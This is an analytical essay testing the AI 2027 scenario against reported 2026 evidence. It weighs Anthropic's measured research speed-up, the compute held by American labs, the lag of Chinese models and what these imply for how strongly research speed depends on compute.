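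## Have real research speeds followed compute shares?

Research speeds have followed compute shares only loosely. Anthropic, the company with the best evidence of AI-driven acceleration, was using less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. Chinese models trail American ones by several months. That lag fits the compute gap, but it is consistent with several different exponents for how research speed scales with compute.

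*AI 2027* describes 2026 in enough detail to check. OpenBrain has a progress multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 could give it a multiplier of 2, and Agent-2 gives it 3. DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and *AI 2027* places the other American companies three to nine months behind. DeepCent is therefore about as far behind as a typical American rival, although Dean expected the main American rivals to have more compute for frontier AI than any single Chinese company. Even in the scenario, compute doesn't determine which companies are ahead in 2026.

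### What the American companies measure

| Company | Compute used, end of 2025 | Result reported in 2026 | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M H100e | Agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | How reliable the agents are |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M H100e | No significant speed-up | Whether progress as a whole is faster |
| Anthropic | 1.19M H100e | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development work | How people and AI divide the work |

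Anthropic's figure comes from metrics that the company proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the automation on a six-level scale that Epoch AI devised. "Leading" means that the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it alone.

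Claude graded its own contribution, which is a weakness. A bigger problem for comparing speeds is that the share of tasks AI does doesn't determine the speedup. If AI made 26% of the work instantaneous and didn't speed up the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, assuming all tasks take equally long. The gain could be much larger if AI also speeds up the tasks it helps with but doesn't do itself.

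OpenAI's 46% covers tasks with very different results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents passed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models. The tasks agents fail can hold up a project even when agents do everything else quickly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, and that the number of experiments per active researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had grown a lot over the same period, so the extra experiments could come from more chips as well as from better agents. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expects overall progress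 to speed up by less than these measures do. Its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, therefore lists agent use as an input and scores on a capability index as an output.

Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 is the most direct evidence, because it covers the overall pace of progress. The lab found no significant speed-up, although its parent company owned about a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI helping to build its own successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI may have started to help much more within a few weeks, or the lab and Kavukcuoglu may have used different standards.

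None of these results is a progress multiplier. That would require an estimate of how fast each company's algorithms would have improved without AI.

### The estimate for Anthropic

METR has come closest to measuring a multiplier. Its staff examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about 15 interviews. Its main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

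Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

From this, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They apparently took 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. Taking 80% of the extra speed on a linear scale would give 1.8, so the choice of scale makes little difference.

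AI 2027's multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which is about half of total progress, so an overall speedup of 1.7 requires a multiplier of 2.4 (the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the full doubling and gets a similar figure, 2 to 3. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain at 2 to 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic seems to be on schedule or a couple of months early. Lifland and colleagues estimate that Anthropic is five months early, presumably because they use a different conversion. Either result is striking for a forecast from April 2025, but the estimate has several weak points.

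Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

The estimated acceleration also depends on which models METR includes and how their scores are analysed. Different analyses of Anthropic's scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, while including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower all-developer figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If 1.4 is right and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the overall speedup is 1.3 and the multiplier is 1.6, about the same as OpenBrain's in early 2026.

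The acceleration looks steady only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that released models alone could show a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it.

A jump could also have other causes. When Mythos appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the jump might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the same possibility and added that such a jump might not last. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR, which had data to test this, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

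Other improvements in method are harder to rule out. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was doing little research then, so a doubling isn't by itself a sign that AI is automating research.

Anthropic's reports point the same way as METR's, though they rely on much of the same data. In August the company said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

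The result surprised the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. They revised their forecasts sharply, but such an unlikely result is also some reason to doubt the measurement.

### Comparing speed with compute

Anthropic used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If that ratio had held for a year and nothing else differed, Anthropic would have fallen 1.7 months behind with b = 0.4, or 3.8 months behind with b = 1. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI, so those lags equal about 2 points and 4.4 points.

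In September 2026, Anthropic's best public model was 2 points behind OpenAI's. That almost exactly matches the prediction from b = 0.4, but it is very weak evidence because the uncertainty in a single score is larger than the difference between the two predictions. Epoch AI, for example, gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic also added compute quickly during 2026.

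Google DeepMind had a third more compute than Anthropic and reported no significant speed-up. But a speed-up compares a company's pace with its own past pace, so DeepMind could be improving quickly without improving any faster than before. Its report is therefore not clear evidence that compute matters little to research speed. Acceleration from AI should also depend mainly on how good a company's AIs are at research and how much its staff use them, as in the formal definition of the multiplier.

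The speed of human researchers offers another, less direct route to b. If research depends heavily on compute, faster researchers soon run out of chips for their ideas, and it takes a very large speedup in labour to double progress. Several people have estimated how large. If doubling AI progress takes a multiplier of 3, and doubling both labour and compute would double the pace of research, then

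b = 1 − log 3 ÷ log (labour speedup)

Kokotajlo and Lifland made the same assumption about labour and compute when they worked out what a company could do with researchers 30 times as fast.

| Source of the estimate | Labour speedup that doubles AI progress | Implied b |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 5 | 0.3 |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | 8 | 0.5 |
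| Cotra's simple model | 9 | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Anthropic staff's reports, combined with METR's doubling | 12 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's earlier statement | about 40 | 0.7 |

The first two rows and the last come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which disputes Anthropic's statement that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Only the fourth row is based on observations of both labour and progress. The others are judgements or models. Cotra gets 9 by assuming that compute and labour matter equally, so that row can't be evidence for b = 0.5.

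The observed row is also weak, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In April 2026, respondents to an Anthropic survey estimated an average speedup of 4. That summer, the AI Futures Project took the survey into account but used a median of only 2 for coding. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that its researchers were more than twice as productive, but some colleagues disagreed. If the true speedup when progress doubled was 4 instead of 12, b would be 0.2.

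The rising difficulty of research could also make b look too high, because some of the apparent dependence on compute in the table could come from harder problems. Cotra points out that ideas get harder to find after months of fast progress, so a lab needs an ever larger labour speedup to keep up its new pace. Cotra thinks a speedup of about 10 times might be needed now, where 4 to 9 times would have been enough at the start.

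### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This average is close to the 6-month gap in AI 2027. It predates most of the acceleration at Anthropic, so the present gap could be quite different.

Whether seven months is consistent with the compute gap depends on what Chinese companies can copy. The table compares OpenAI with one Chinese company, using the rough ratios for the end of 2025. The middle columns assume the two started level at the beginning of 2023, had the same compute ratio throughout the next three years and shared nothing. The last column assumes they always have the same algorithms and differ only in compute.

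| OpenAI's compute to the Chinese company's | Lag with b = 0.4, nothing shared | Lag with b = 1, nothing shared | Lag with the same algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 to 1 | 10 months | 20 months | 4 months |
| 4.4 to 1 | 16 months | 28 months | 7 months |

The last column is based on the leader's compute growing 3.4-fold a year, as Dean forecast. A company with 1/4.4 of the compute then has as much as the leader had about 14.5 months earlier. Since compute provides only half of AI progress and the algorithms are the same, the lag in ability is half as long, or about 7 months.

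The seven-month average fits the last column best. It is well below what b = 1 predicts for companies working in isolation, and somewhat below what b = 0.4 predicts. The gap should also have grown every year if the companies worked in isolation, but stayed constant if they had the same algorithms. Chinese companies have probably had access to most of the important American methods.

If so, the gap contains little information about b. A company that can copy better algorithms doesn't need compute to discover them. Its smaller training runs would leave it months behind even if b were zero.

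### What could distort the gap

Methods spread most simply through published research. When a company describes a new training method, its competitors can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Openly released models help in the same way, and researchers carry knowledge when they change jobs. Methods can also be stolen. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

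A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which passes on abilities that the leader used a great deal of compute to develop. This works best for a company that is close behind. It can't take the follower past the leader, so it makes a compute deficit look less serious than it would be for a company trying to lead.

Release dates understate the American lead. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases a model of the same quality seven months after that, the real gap is closer to ten months. Chinese companies may also hold models back, in which case only the difference between the two delays affects the gap. The delays are especially important for research speed because a company can use its unreleased models to build the next ones.

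Benchmark scores can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. A company that knows which tests people will use can train for them, and its scores will then overstate how useful its model is for research. METR has suggested that some developers tune their models more than Anthropic does, and this applies to comparisons between countries too. Most benchmark tasks are also well defined and have answers that are easy to check, while research involves deciding what to try.

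Converting scores to months can also mislead. At 14 points a year, a seven-month gap is about 8 points. If the American frontier now moves twice as fast, the same 8 points is only three and a half months, although the Chinese models are no closer in ability. If the gap stayed at seven months, the Chinese models would be falling further behind in ability.

Most of these effects make Chinese companies look closer than they would be if they had to do all their own research. One works the other way, since Chinese companies probably get less useful work out of each H100e and are therefore overcoming a larger compute gap than the difference in chip counts.

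### What this says about the exponent

The case for compute is stronger than a comparison of American companies suggests. Chips are evidently scarce at OpenAI. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important constraint as AI removes other bottlenecks. If so, b was lower in 2026 than it will be in 2027. The gap between China and the United States is also about the size that their difference in training compute would produce.

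The case for skill, data and openness is that some companies have done well with less compute. Anthropic kept up with OpenAI with two thirds as much, and DeepSeek became one of China's strongest developers with barely 1% of the world's compute. Chinese companies have stayed within about a year of the frontier for most of three years, despite export controls. That couldn't have happened if compute were decisive and methods didn't spread.

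These positions are compatible. Compute may matter a lot for making discoveries and much less for following someone else's, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly about following. It counts against b = 1 only for companies that share nothing. The figures for labour at Anthropic suggest a value between 0.2 and 0.7, which includes the authors' 0.4 and the later model's eventual 0.65. But those figures depend on staff surveys and an assumed formula, so they give little support for 0.4 and no good reason to replace it.

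A better test would need a company whose compute changed suddenly while its staff and AIs stayed the same. Anthropic could provide this test if SpaceX took back Colossus 1, but the site's 280,000 H100e were about 9% of what Anthropic was probably using in the third quarter of 2026. Losing them would slow its research by about 4% if b = 0.4 and 9% if b = 1, a difference far too small for METR's method to detect.
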